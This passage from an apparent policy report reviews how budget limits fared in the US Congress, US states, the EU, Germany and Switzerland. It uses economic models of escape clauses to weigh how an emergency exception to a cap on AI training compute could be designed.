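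Congress then raised the Budget Control Act's caps on discretionary spending in four two-year deals, passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The table draws on the Eno Center for Transportation's *Discretionary Spending Caps Under the Budget Control Act* (2019). Its final figures also draw on the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Original cap ($bn) | After automatic reduction ($bn) | Final cap ($bn) |
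|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 968 | 1,012 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 995 | 1,014 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,017 | 1,067 |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,093 | 1,244 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,119 | 1,288 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,298 |

The four deals added about $758 billion to the reduced caps. Each would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and each passed because few members wanted the lower caps that would otherwise have applied. Without a deal in 2019, for example, the combined cap would have dropped by $126 billion, or 10 per cent, in one year, according to *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits* (Congressional Research Service). Many Republicans wanted more for defence and many Democrats wanted more for domestic programmes. In 2013 and 2015 they raised both caps by equal amounts. All four deals also extended a separate round of automatic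 cuts to benefit programmes, eventually to 2029, so Congress partly offset the higher spending with promised future savings.

The caps did have some effect. Over the eight years, the final caps total $9.20 trillion, almost the same as the $9.17 trillion in the original schedule. Congress reversed the automatic reduction and moved spending from the early years to the later ones. But it also spent almost $1 trillion outside the caps, by the Senate Budget Committee's count, partly by designating money as war or emergency funding.

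According to testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, discretionary spending fell by almost 17 per cent after inflation between 2011 and 2018. Much of that decline came from lower war spending and the end of the stimulus programme that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much the caps contributed.

### Pay-as-you-go and its scorecards

Congress enacted a new pay-as-you-go law in 2010, again in a bill that raised the debt limit. The White House budget office keeps two scorecards, which spread the estimated cost of new tax and benefit laws over five and ten years. A law that adds $10 billion to deficits over five years appears on the five-year scorecard as $2 billion a year. At the end of a congressional session, if either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year, the president must order automatic cuts large enough to cover it.

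No president has ever had to order spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) adds up the costs that Congress kept off the law's scorecards or removed from them up to 2025.

| Method | Five-year scorecard ($tn) | Ten-year scorecard ($tn) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the 2010 law, including emergencies | 2.48 | 2.40 |
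| Clauses in later laws that exempt those laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Laws that cancelled existing balances | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

Congress exempted most of the money through new legislation rather than through the exceptions in the original law. It postponed the costs of its 2021 legislation, then cancelled them in December 2024. Laws passed in 2025, mainly a large package of tax cuts, left a cost of $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) records that one sentence in a government funding law set this to zero. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that benefit programmes would otherwise have lost up to $200 billion.

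Opponents of the tax cuts had enough votes to block the law's exemption from pay-as-you-go cuts. Republicans passed the tax cuts by a simple majority through reconciliation, but *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (Congressional Research Service) explains that a clause exempting a law from the pay-as-you-go scorecards may be out of order in a reconciliation bill. The exemption therefore went into a government funding bill, which needed 60 votes and got exactly 60, eight of them from the Democratic side. Blocking the bill would have meant cuts to programmes that Democrats support, including up to 4 per cent of Medicare, and would have prolonged a 43-day government shutdown. We therefore can't tell from the vote what those eight senators thought of pay-as-you-go.

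These totals slightly overstate the failure because Congress planned some of the exceptions from the start. The rule may also have discouraged members from introducing some bills.

### The debt limit

The debt limit restricts how much the Treasury may borrow but not how much Congress may spend, so when borrowing reaches the limit, the government can run short of money for spending Congress has already approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's report on the Budget Control Act, Congress has raised the limit about once a year, on average, since creating it in 1917. The limit was $14.3 trillion in early 2011 and $41.1 trillion after the tax law of July 2025.

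Congress can raise the debt limit through ordinary legislation, and a reconciliation bill can do so without 60 votes, as Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress* notes. The limit has failed to cap debt, but it has given fiscal conservatives a regular opportunity to bargain. Congress enacted the deficit targets of 1985, their revision in 1987, the pay-as-you-go law of 2010 and the spending caps of 2011 each together with an increase in the debt limit.

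### Tax and spending limits in the states

State constitutions contain much more durable rules. LSE (2019) counted 16 states whose constitutions require a supermajority of legislators for at least some tax increases. The best known is California, where voters approved Proposition 13 in 1978. It capped property tax at 1 per cent of assessed value, limited increases in that value until the property changed hands, and required a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to raise any state tax.

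Proposition 13 is a one-way rule, because the legislature can still cut taxes by a simple majority. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea* argues against such rules. In another piece, the Center points out that under these rules legislators can create a tax break by a simple majority but need a supermajority to remove it, whereas a simple majority can end a spending programme. Interest groups therefore have good reason to ask for help through tax breaks. A one-way compute cap could create the opposite incentive, since any reduction, even a mistaken one, would be hard to reverse.

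California's legislature needs a two-thirds vote to raise taxes, but voters can raise them by simple majority in a ballot measure, as they did in 2012. In 2010, voters extended the two-thirds rule to more kinds of charges.

The Gann limit, which Californians adopted in 1979, fared worse. It allowed most state and local spending from tax revenue to grow only in line with population and the cost of living, and required governments to return any excess. In 1987 it forced its first large refund, of about $1.1 billion. Voters gave schools a claim on future excess revenue in 1988 and changed the formula in 1990 so that the limit grew faster.

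Colorado's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, a constitutional amendment from 1992, requires voter approval for tax increases. It also limits the growth of state revenue to inflation plus population growth, and the state must refund anything above that. When revenue fell in a recession, later limits were calculated from the lower amount, so the limit was permanently reduced. In 2005, after this had happened, voters suspended the revenue limit for five years and agreed to a more generous one afterwards. In 2019 they rejected a proposal to let the state keep all excess revenue permanently.

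Supermajority rules can also push governments towards taxes that the rules do not cover. Arkansas has required a supermajority for many tax increases since 1934, but not for sales taxes. Tax Notes reports that the state had raised sales taxes six times since then, but that its first income tax increase since 1929 came in 1971.

### Do the rules change budgets?

Simply comparing states with and without supermajority rules can mislead. Voters who dislike taxes may be more likely to adopt such a rule, and their state would have had low taxes anyway, so the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases* (Knight, 2000) points out that the comparison can also understate the effect. In Knight's model, a legislature controlled by a pro-tax party adopts the rule to limit its own leaders' control of the agenda, so states with the rule start out with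 higher taxes.

Knight estimated the effect of supermajority rules on taxes in two ways. He used fixed effects, which compare each state with itself over time and so remove any lasting difference in attitudes. He then used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution to predict which states would have a supermajority rule. This works if that difficulty affects taxes only through the rule. He concluded that supermajority requirements had significantly reduced taxes. One objection to the second method is that states with easily amended constitutions may also adopt other tax limits, which would lower taxes too.

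In *The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California*, Lee (2014) estimates that the state's two-thirds rule reduced taxes other than property tax by an average of $1.44 for every $100 of personal income, or 21 per cent of the tax burden, from 1979 to 2008. Lee compared California with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the rule. California changed its property tax and adopted the Gann limit at almost the same time as the two-thirds rule, so the estimate may include some of their effects.

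Lee found that the effect appeared immediately and then weakened. PoliSciData's *How Do US States Navigate Supermajority Tax Rules Over Time?* summarises a study of many states, which similarly found that the rules restrained tax increases at first but lost influence after about a decade.

More recent work is less favourable. Hankins (2022), in *Revisiting the effect of supermajority requirements on fiscal outcomes*, studied the states from 1960 to 2008. The usual before-and-after method suggested that supermajority rules lowered spending and taxes, but it assumes that states with and without the rules had been following similar trends beforehand, and they had not. When Hankins matched states that adopted a rule with similar states that had not, he found no robust effect.

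Research on fiscal rules in general has the same weakness. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined 30 studies of numerical limits on budgets, which appeared to show that such limits restrain governments. But prudent governments are more likely to adopt limits in the first place (almost 85 per cent of Swiss voters approved their country's debt brake in 2001), and studies that ignore this tend to exaggerate the limits' effect. An earlier version of the paper also found that journals were more likely than working papers to report significant restraining effects, which suggests that some weaker results never reach a journal. Once Heinemann and colleagues allowed for both problems, the combined effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. The size of any effect is therefore uncertain, but this does not show that the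 limits have no effect.

### The European Union's deficit rules

EU governments have agreed to keep their deficits within 3 per cent of national output and their debt within 60 per cent. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, tracks compliance with these and related limits and has found that governments meet them a little more than half the time.

Enforcing the EU's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP depended on governments voting against one another. In November 2003, when France and Germany were both over the limit, the EU's finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedures against them. The European Court of Justice annulled part of that decision the next year, and in 2005 the governments made the rules more flexible.

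In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule for most penalties on countries that use the euro. A penalty proposed by the European Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes to reject it, so the supermajority is needed to block a fine rather than to impose it. But the change did not bind the Commission, which must propose a fine before ministers can vote on it. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and no government has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

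### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | Adopted | Who could loosen it | First major loosening or bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's two-thirds rule for taxes | 1978 | voters | none |
| Gann limit | 1979 | voters | 1990 |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets | 1985 | Congress | 1987 |
| Budget Enforcement Act | 1990 | Congress | 1999 |
| Colorado's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights | 1992 | voters | 2005 |
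| Pay-as-you-go law | 2010 | Congress | 2011 |
| Budget Control Act caps | 2011 | Congress | 2013 |

The limits that only voters could loosen lasted at least eleven years, while three of the four that Congress could loosen lasted two years or less. This is weak evidence, because there are only seven cases, all well known, and the states that wrote limits into their constitutions had unusually strong popular support for them. Still, it makes sense that a legislature would quickly change a rule that restricts only itself.

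The Budget Enforcement Act is the exception among the federal limits. It protected a bargain Congress had already made and held Congress responsible only for its own decisions, whereas the deficit targets required savings that nobody had agreed on. The Gann limit and Colorado's revenue limit survived until they began to hurt, the first through a refund and the second through a recession. A compute cap set well above the largest current training run could similarly look secure for years without being tested.

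Another advantage of California's two-thirds rule was that nothing dramatic happens when the legislature fails to raise a tax. When Congress fails to act on a spending limit, soldiers, hospitals or bondholders may go unpaid, so the senators who could block a change come under pressure to allow it. A compute cap would be closer to the California rule. If a bill to raise the cap failed, developers could not do larger training runs, but no existing service would stop. Senators with the deciding votes could still come under intense pressure if people thought a rival country was training larger models.

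## Why a limit may need an escape clause

Even supporters of a compute cap might want to exceed it if a rival country trained larger models, or if a larger model could help design a vaccine during a pandemic. A rigid cap forbids these training runs along with those that a developer wants for profit and a sympathetic minister calls urgent. Economists describe this problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Removing choices in advance keeps later decision-makers from giving in to temptation, but it also keeps them from acting on knowledge that the drafters lacked.

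A limit can also be too rigid to last. The US Congress abandoned the deficit targets it set in 1985 when they came to require cuts of about a third in the programmes they covered. An escape clause gives a government that is struggling to meet a limit an option short of abandoning it.

### The parts of an escape clause

An escape clause has seven parts. If the drafter leaves one out, whoever applies the clause will have to decide it. The examples in the table come from a hypothetical clause in a 10^25 FLOP cap on training compute.

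| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | which circumstances open the clause | another state has trained a model above the cap |
| Decider | who rules that the trigger has occurred | a panel of judges and scientists |
| Standard of proof | how sure the decider must be | clear and convincing evidence from inspectors |
| Scope | what becomes lawful, and for whom | one run of up to 10^26 FLOP at one named site |
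| Duration | how long the exception lasts | 180 days |
| Cost of use | what the user gives up | no further exception for five years |
| Route back | how the limit resumes | the extra chips go into sealed storage and inspectors take custody of the model |

Strength in one part of an escape clause can make up for weakness in another. For example, a vague trigger does less damage if an independent panel has to see strong evidence before allowing an exception. But even a precise trigger is worth little if the minister who wants the exception also decides whether the trigger applies. In the economic models, the most important part is what a government must give up to use the clause.

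### Putting a price on the override

Suppose that a decider chooses each year whether to lift a limit. Lifting it harms society by 10 in an ordinary year and benefits society by 60 in an emergency. The decider overvalues lifting by 20, perhaps because developers fund its campaigns, so it perceives a gain of 10 in an ordinary year and 80 in an emergency. With no penalty for lifting, it lifts the limit every year. With a penalty of 30 each time, it lifts the limit only in emergencies.

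| | Ordinary year | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| True value of lifting the limit | −10 | +60 |
| Value to a decider with a bias of 20 | +10 | +80 |
| The same, after a cost of 30 | −20 | +50 |
| Value to a decider with a bias of 100 | +90 | +160 |
| The same, after a cost of 30 | +60 | +130 |

With a bias of 20, the decider now lifts the limit only in emergencies. Any override cost between 10 and 80 has this effect, so the drafters don't need to know the decider's bias exactly. Over ten years with one emergency, society loses 30 if the decider can lift the limit freely (a gain of 60 minus nine losses of 10). Society gains and loses nothing under a rigid limit, and gains 60 under a limit with an override.

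That last figure assumes that the decider's loss leaves nobody else worse off. If the loss of 30 is also a loss to society, such as a delay that helps no one, the net gain falls to 30. A wasteful loss between 60 and 80 would still restrict the clause to emergencies, but each use would leave society worse off.

With a bias of 100, a cost of 30 no longer deters the decider, who sees a gain of 90 even in an ordinary year and so accepts the cost and lifts the limit every time. A cost between 90 and 160 would again deter the decider in ordinary years only. But if that cost is a real loss to society, it exceeds the gain of 60 from lifting the limit, and a rigid limit is better. In this example, that is true once the bias exceeds 70. The bias could easily be larger than that for a government that believes it is in a race with a rival, or whose largest companies have billions at stake.

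In 1992 Suzanne Lohmann published the best-known model of an override that carries a penalty, applied to monetary policy. A government is tempted to raise employment through surprise inflation, but the public expects this, so prices rise without any lasting gain in jobs. The government therefore appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker reacts too weakly when a recession hits. Lohmann lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty, and finds that the best penalty is above zero but finite. In ordinary times their disagreement is too small to justify the penalty. In an extreme downturn the government would accept it, so the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled.

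In Lohmann's model, the government never uses its power to override the central banker, but having that power changes what the banker does. An agency that administered a compute cap might also grant an exemption in a grave case because it expected the legislature to step in otherwise, so a long period without overrides wouldn't prove that the power had no effect. The model assumes that the government and the banker both see how bad the downturn is and know how much the government would lose by using the override. But politicians and regulators could disagree sharply over whether a rival's training run was an emergency.

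### When only the decider knows how great the need is

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a decider whose claims nobody can check. Their main case is a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. They also apply the results to limits on public spending, where voters value government spending and the administration in office values it even more. In advance, the person judges a plan by

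θU(c) + W(k)

where c is spending now, k is what remains for later, and U and W measure the satisfaction from each. The number θ is the need for spending now, which varies and which only the person observes. When the time comes, the person judges by

θU(c) + βW(k)

with β between 0 and 1. A lower β means that later needs count for less, so the temptation is stronger. The only available remedy is to remove some options beforehand. Nobody can fine the person for spending or compensate them for holding back.

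Consider a case in which the need for spending, θ, is twice as high in an emergency as in an ordinary year. If β is above one half, the best rule lets the person spend more in an emergency. If β is one half or below, the best rule that wastes nothing sets the same spending for both, because a tempted person in an ordinary year behaves as if θ were θ/β. When β is one half, that equals the real need in an emergency, so any option generous enough for emergencies also attracts the person in ordinary years. The same thing happens in the numerical example when the bias exceeds 70.

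When there are many levels of need, Amador and colleagues find the conditions under which the best rule is a plain limit, which allows complete freedom below it and no exceptions above it. Over the range where the limit doesn't bind, the sum F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ) must not fall as θ rises. Here F(θ) is the share of cases with a need of θ or less, and f(θ) is how common cases are around θ. Roughly, the condition fails if cases become rare very quickly as the need grows. When it holds, adding exceptions to a plain limit makes things worse, because people with the most urgent needs would use them to spend more than they would have approved in advance for any level of need.

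Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two of that paper's results. They showed that the best rule can require deliberate waste even with only two levels of need, and that the waste can fall on those with the greatest need. Slow procedures and heavy paperwork might therefore be useful in an escape clause if they deter false claims more than they hurt people with real ones.

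The case for a plain limit depends on nobody being able to check the claimed need. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) allow the need to be inspected at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decider chooses freely below the threshold, but must request an inspection to go above it, and then gets whatever the facts justify. In the numerical example, an inspection that cost 5 would leave a gain of 55 from each emergency, even with a bias of 100. Verification is better in this respect than a cost of use, which has to grow with the bias.

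In an earlier version of the paper, Halac and Yared found that when inspections are expensive, the best rule may require them only for medium-sized requests. A very large action can go unchecked because someone with a moderate need wouldn't want it. That reasoning would be dangerous under a compute cap, since a developer with no emergency may want the largest run it can get. If the inspecting side cannot commit in advance to inspections that are not worth their cost, the threshold with an escape clause is always best.

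A claim about compute could be easy or nearly impossible to check, depending on what triggers the escape clause. Inspectors could confirm that a power failure had delayed a licensed run. Establishing that a foreign laboratory had secretly exceeded the cap would be much harder, and the evidence might come from an intelligence service that reports to the government asking for the exception.

A rule also needs penalties that the decider will suffer. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach. The rule should tolerate breaches in severe crises only if the available penalties are weak and such crises are rare. When penalties are weak, preventing a breach in the worst year would require a looser limit in every year, which would do more harm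 than an occasional breach. A government then has reason to set a strict limit that it expects to break occasionally.

These models mostly treat each year as separate, but emergencies tend to last. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2012) allows for this. In its model, the best rule agreed in advance relaxes discipline after a bad year and restores it after a good one. A long series of bad years could leave the government with as much debt as it could carry, and the government would want to rewrite the rule along the way. A plan to restore the limit only once the emergency ends can therefore fail if the emergency lasts a long time, which is a reason to give each exception a fixed end date as well.

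### A price that states pay voluntarily

No court can force a state to pay for using a treaty's escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why it might pay anyway. They model two countries that both gain from low trade barriers, though each would gain more in the short run by raising its own. In some years, pressure from domestic firms makes this temptation unexpectedly strong. If the treaty has no escape clause and one breach ends cooperation for good, a country keeps its word as long as

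gain from breaking the treaty now < δ/(1 − δ) × yearly value of cooperation

where δ is the weight that the country gives to next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.9 and cooperation is worth 10 a year, the right-hand side is 90. The treaty survives a temptation of 80 but not one of 120. (Possible later breakdowns would reduce the 90 somewhat.)

With an escape clause, a country can raise its barriers for one period by paying 40. If it would gain 120 by raising them, it does better to pay and then resume cooperating than to break the agreement and lose future cooperation that it values at more than 40. The other country accepts this because it may need the clause itself later. The treaty organisation only has to confirm that the country has paid.

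The penalty for using the escape clause has to be moderate. If it is very low, countries use the clause constantly and the treaty achieves little. If it is above a critical level, which Rosendorff and Milner call K, accepting the penalty is worse for a country than losing the treaty, so no country uses the clause and the first severe shock ends the agreement. They also argue that a clause makes a treaty easier to sign, since no government has to accept terms it can never escape.

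The evidence given for the model fits it but doesn't test it. The main safeguard clause in the postwar trade rules entitled exporters to compensation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which gave similar protection without requiring compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties usually let parties withdraw but not suspend their obligations temporarily. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. A compute treaty would probably be closer to trade, because developers, investors and chip makers would all press for relief. Their model also has two identical countries. In practice, the government that gives in more easily to its industry would want a lower penalty for using the escape clause, and the two sides could struggle to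 agree on one.

### Who pays, and who looks for emergencies

A penalty for overriding a limit works only if it affects the person who decides to override. Obstfeld (1991) makes this point in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, about governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may devalue in a crisis. A fixed penalty that falls only on society will not lead the official to follow the best rule. The penalty has to hurt the official and preferably nobody else, such as a salary cut that goes back into the budget.

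A treaty might charge the national treasury 30 for each use of the clause. If the minister who decides has the same bias of 20 as before and gives the charge only a fifth of its weight, it counts as 6 against a perceived gain of 10, so the minister lifts the limit every year. The charge would have to exceed 50 to deter the minister in ordinary years, and it would then use up most of the public's gain of 60 in an emergency.

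Defenders of escape clauses can answer that a limit without one gets broken anyway, leaving the public to bear the consequences with no formal decision to challenge. Fiscal constitutions cannot set a policy for every shock, as Halac and Yared point out, so a government may well face a crisis that the drafters of a rigid limit never considered. This answer is persuasive for governments that would have broken the limit anyway, but a clause doesn't ensure that they will use it instead of getting around the limit in another way. Although the American pay-as-you-go law of 2010 had exceptions for emergencies, Congress still kept most of the costs off its scorecards by passing new exemptions.

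An escape clause can also encourage people to look for emergencies. The example fixes the number of emergencies, but a real decider can present an ordinary year as one, and a formal declaration may make lifting the limit more respectable. If that reduces the political penalty from 30 to 8, a decider with a bias of 20 will lift the limit in ordinary years too.

Expectations can have the same effect without any dishonesty. In Obstfeld's model, workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and gives the government a stronger reason to devalue. In one of his numerical examples, the same penalty for the policymaker can produce a 13.5 per cent or a 44.6 per cent chance of devaluation, depending only on what people expect. On his measure of harm, the first outcome scores 1.90 and the second 2.65, compared with 2.16 for a permanently fixed rate. A government that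 cannot tell which outcome it will get might therefore prefer no clause. Something similar could happen with a compute cap. Developers who expected an exception would buy chips and hire staff for it, and the idle equipment and threatened jobs would become arguments for granting one.

Defenders of an escape clause can also argue that without one, governments look for loopholes. A minister who cannot declare an emergency may redefine "training" or tell inspectors to look elsewhere. The trade figures support this, since governments that found the safeguard clause too burdensome turned to less demanding forms of protection. Still, some officials who would never secretly break the law will readily use a lawful exception. An escape clause therefore adds cases in which the limit is exceeded, and it reduces the total only if enough officials who would otherwise have evaded the limit use a procedure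 that can refuse them.

### When one breach does irreversible harm

The case for attaching a penalty to an escape clause assumes that society can absorb a mistake. In Obstfeld's model, for example, the policymaker can ignore the future when deciding whether to devalue a currency, because today's choice doesn't affect later periods. If one training run could cause permanent damage, several of the argument's assumptions fail together.

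In the numerical example, lifting the limit in an emergency always gains 60. Suppose instead that one lifting in a hundred also causes a permanent loss of 10,000. That averages to a loss of 100 per lifting, so lifting the limit does more harm than good even in a genuine emergency, and a clause that screened out every false claim would still make society worse off. Lifting the limit would be worthwhile on average only if the permanent loss were below 6,000. Nobody can currently estimate the chance or size of such a loss from an AI model with anything like the precision this calculation requires.

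In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country that uses the escape clause raises its trade barriers, pays a penalty and returns to cooperating in the next period. A developer can stop training when an exception expires, but the AI model it has trained still exists. A later payment may not compensate anyone either, because if the damage were as severe as Scher and colleagues fear, nobody would survive to receive it. A decision-maker who expected that would not be deterred by the prospect of paying.

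Legislators also lose the chance to learn from experience if an early mistake is catastrophic. Otherwise, if they set the cost at 30 and the decider's bias turned out to be 100, they would notice that the decider was lifting the limit every year and could raise the cost above 90. A clause for a dangerous activity therefore has to rely more on its trigger, decider and standard of proof, which operate before the run, than on any cost imposed later.

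Refusing an exception can also do irreversible harm. If a rival were close to completing a dangerous system and a larger model were the only defence, a panel that waited for better evidence might decide too late. Waiting normally has an advantage because a government can still lift a cap later but cannot undo a training run it has allowed. The size of that advantage depends on how much time the emergency leaves for a decision, and the people asking for an exception will usually say there is very little.

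## Emergency declarations in spending limits

Governments that limit their own spending or borrowing usually allow themselves to exceed the limit in an emergency. These escape clauses differ in who declares the emergency, how it ends and whether the government must later offset the extra spending.

| Rule | Who declares | How it ends | What the government must make up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| German debt brake | a majority of all members of the Bundestag | with the fiscal year | the borrowing, under a repayment plan |
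| Swiss debt brake | a majority of all members of each chamber | covers only the approved sum | the spending, normally within six years |
| EU general escape clause | finance ministers, on the European Commission's recommendation | since 2024, after a year unless ministers extend it | nothing, but the ordinary limits return |
| EU national escape clause | the same ministers, at a member state's request | on a fixed date | nothing, but the ordinary limits return |
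| US emergency designation | Congress and the president | covers only the designated sum | nothing |
| US National Emergencies Act | the president | after a year unless the president renews it, or earlier by order of the president or act of Congress | nothing |

The National Emergencies Act is the main American law on how emergencies begin and end. It does not limit spending, but a president used it in 2019 to pay for something Congress had declined to fund.

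### Germany's emergency clause

Germany wrote its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. The rule limits the federal government's structural borrowing (borrowing adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of national output a year, or 14 billion euros in an economy of 4 trillion. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency that the government cannot control and that seriously harms public finances, but it must adopt a repayment plan at the same time.

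The Bundestag declared emergencies for 2020, 2021 and 2022. It adopted a plan to repay the resulting debt from 2028 to 2058, so most of the politicians who approved the borrowing will never have to budget for the repayments.

One of these declarations led to a constitutional case, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) summarises. In April 2021 the Bundestag declared an emergency and raised that year's authorised borrowing from about 180 billion to 240 billion euros. The government did not need the extra 60 billion. Early in 2022, a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats retroactively amended the 2021 budget to move the unused authorisation into a fund for climate and energy projects.

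Under the transfer, all 60 billion counted as debt for 2021, when the limit was suspended. If the fund then borrowed 15 billion in 2024, that sum would not count towards the 2024 limit, and the government could still borrow its usual 14 billion.

The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, challenged the transfer, and in November 2023 the court declared the law void. It gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

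- The legislature had not shown a factual connection between the pandemic and the climate projects, many of which the government had planned long before.
- An emergency declaration covers one fiscal year, so the government may not store up emergency borrowing for later years.
- Parliament had passed the supplementary budget after the end of the year it was supposed to govern.

Waldhoff's *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom* calls this ruling the court's first authoritative interpretation of the debt brake. The court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency, and it does not review whether emergency borrowing is proportionate. But it requires the legislature to give fuller reasons the longer a crisis lasts and the more often it borrows in response. By early 2022 the pandemic had lasted almost two years, and the government had not explained what its earlier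 emergency spending had achieved.

Similar principles would suit exemptions from a compute cap. If a regulator allowed a large training run to help design a vaccine, the developer could not save the permission for another year or use it for an unrelated model.

### From the emergency clause to the constitution

The ruling left a shortfall in the federal budget. The coalition first invoked the emergency clause again, this time for 2023, a step discussed in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*. The Bundestag approved the declaration in mid-December 2023 to cover about 45 billion euros of borrowing, most of which had already been spent on energy subsidies.

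The Free Democrats and their leader, Finance Minister Christian Lindner, refused to suspend the limit again to pay for aid to Ukraine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed Lindner in November 2024, and the coalition collapsed.

The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 on a promise to keep the debt brake. Two days later their leader, Friedrich Merz, ruled out reforming it in the near future, according to *Merz und die Schuldenbremse*. On 18 March the outgoing Bundestag amended the constitution by 512 votes to 206. *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse* explains that the amendment exempts defence and security spending above 1 per cent of national output, allows a debt-financed fund of up to 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate neutrality, and lets the federal states borrow more.

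The old parliament voted because the new one might have refused. Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens would together have been seven votes short.

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed for a one-year emergency | 367 | 316 |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 489 | 420 |
| Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | 403 | 328 |
| The same parties with the Greens | 520 | 413 |

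The two parties that were about to govern had enough votes in either parliament to declare an emergency by themselves. They sought a two-thirds majority instead and, according to Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025), made significant changes to the bill to win over the Greens. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports that members of four other parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, without success.

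The court's ruling helps explain this choice. Rearmament takes many years, and the emergency clause would have required the government to declare an emergency every year, justify each one more fully than the last, and plan the repayment. An amendment permanently removed all three requirements.

The ruling was only one cause. In June 2022, well before the ruling, parliament amended the constitution to create a 100-billion-euro fund for the armed forces. Merz says the public quarrel between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky on 28 February 2025 convinced him that Europe must do far more for its own defence. The quarrel explains the exemption for defence better than it explains the infrastructure fund, since German bridges had been decaying for years.

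As a result, the German government plans to spend about 150 billion euros on defence in 2027 and to borrow two thirds of it, according to taz's *Wirtschaftsexperten zu Haushalt für 2027*. The Stability Council, a federal and state body that monitors public finances, expects public debt to rise from 62.8 per cent of national output in 2025 to 78.25 per cent in 2030, cash's *Expertengremium rechnet mit stark steigender Verschuldung in Deutschland* reports. Defenders of the borrowing, including the finance minister Lars Klingbeil, argue that delaying the investment would cost much more in the long run.

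Closing the exemption would take another two-thirds vote. In November 2026, the government's council of economic experts recommended that the government phase out debt financing for defence from 2031 and write the timetable into the constitution. The coalition cannot agree on how to reform the debt brake, and the commission it appointed to design a reform reportedly could not agree either. Klingbeil was to receive three different proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).

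Drafters of a compute cap could face the same problem. If the emergency clause is too narrow to cover something a large majority wants, such as military training runs, that majority may permanently exempt the whole category. A somewhat wider clause with an end date might weaken the cap less.

### Switzerland's amortisation account

Germany modelled its debt brake on Switzerland's, which took effect in 2003. The Swiss constitution already required the government to pay off its accumulated deficit, but according to the Swiss Federal Administration's *The debt brake*, this requirement had no effect in practice. The 2003 rule caps each year's spending at the revenue the government would collect in a normal economy.

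The Swiss Parliament can raise the ceiling for exceptional needs. The *Bundesverfassung*, Switzerland's constitution, requires for this what Swiss lawyers call a qualified majority, which is not a supermajority but an absolute majority of the members of each chamber. That means 101 of 200 in the National Council and 24 of 46 in the Council of States, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

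The stronger restraint is that the government must later make up for the extra spending. It records ordinary spending above the ceiling in a compensation account, and later budgets must offset any deficit there. It records extraordinary spending in a separate amortisation account and normally has six years to clear a shortfall.

This worked for moderate sums, but during the COVID-19 pandemic Switzerland made 30 billion francs available. Clearing the shortfall in six years would have required 4 or 5 billion a year in cuts or taxes. Parliament extended the deadline to 2035 instead. Swissinfo reported that the government's proposal also allowed four more years in special circumstances. According to the Federal Finance Administration (2022), the government planned to pay back 2.3 billion a year, with 1 billion from money left over in the ordinary budget and 1.3 billion from the central bank's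 profits.

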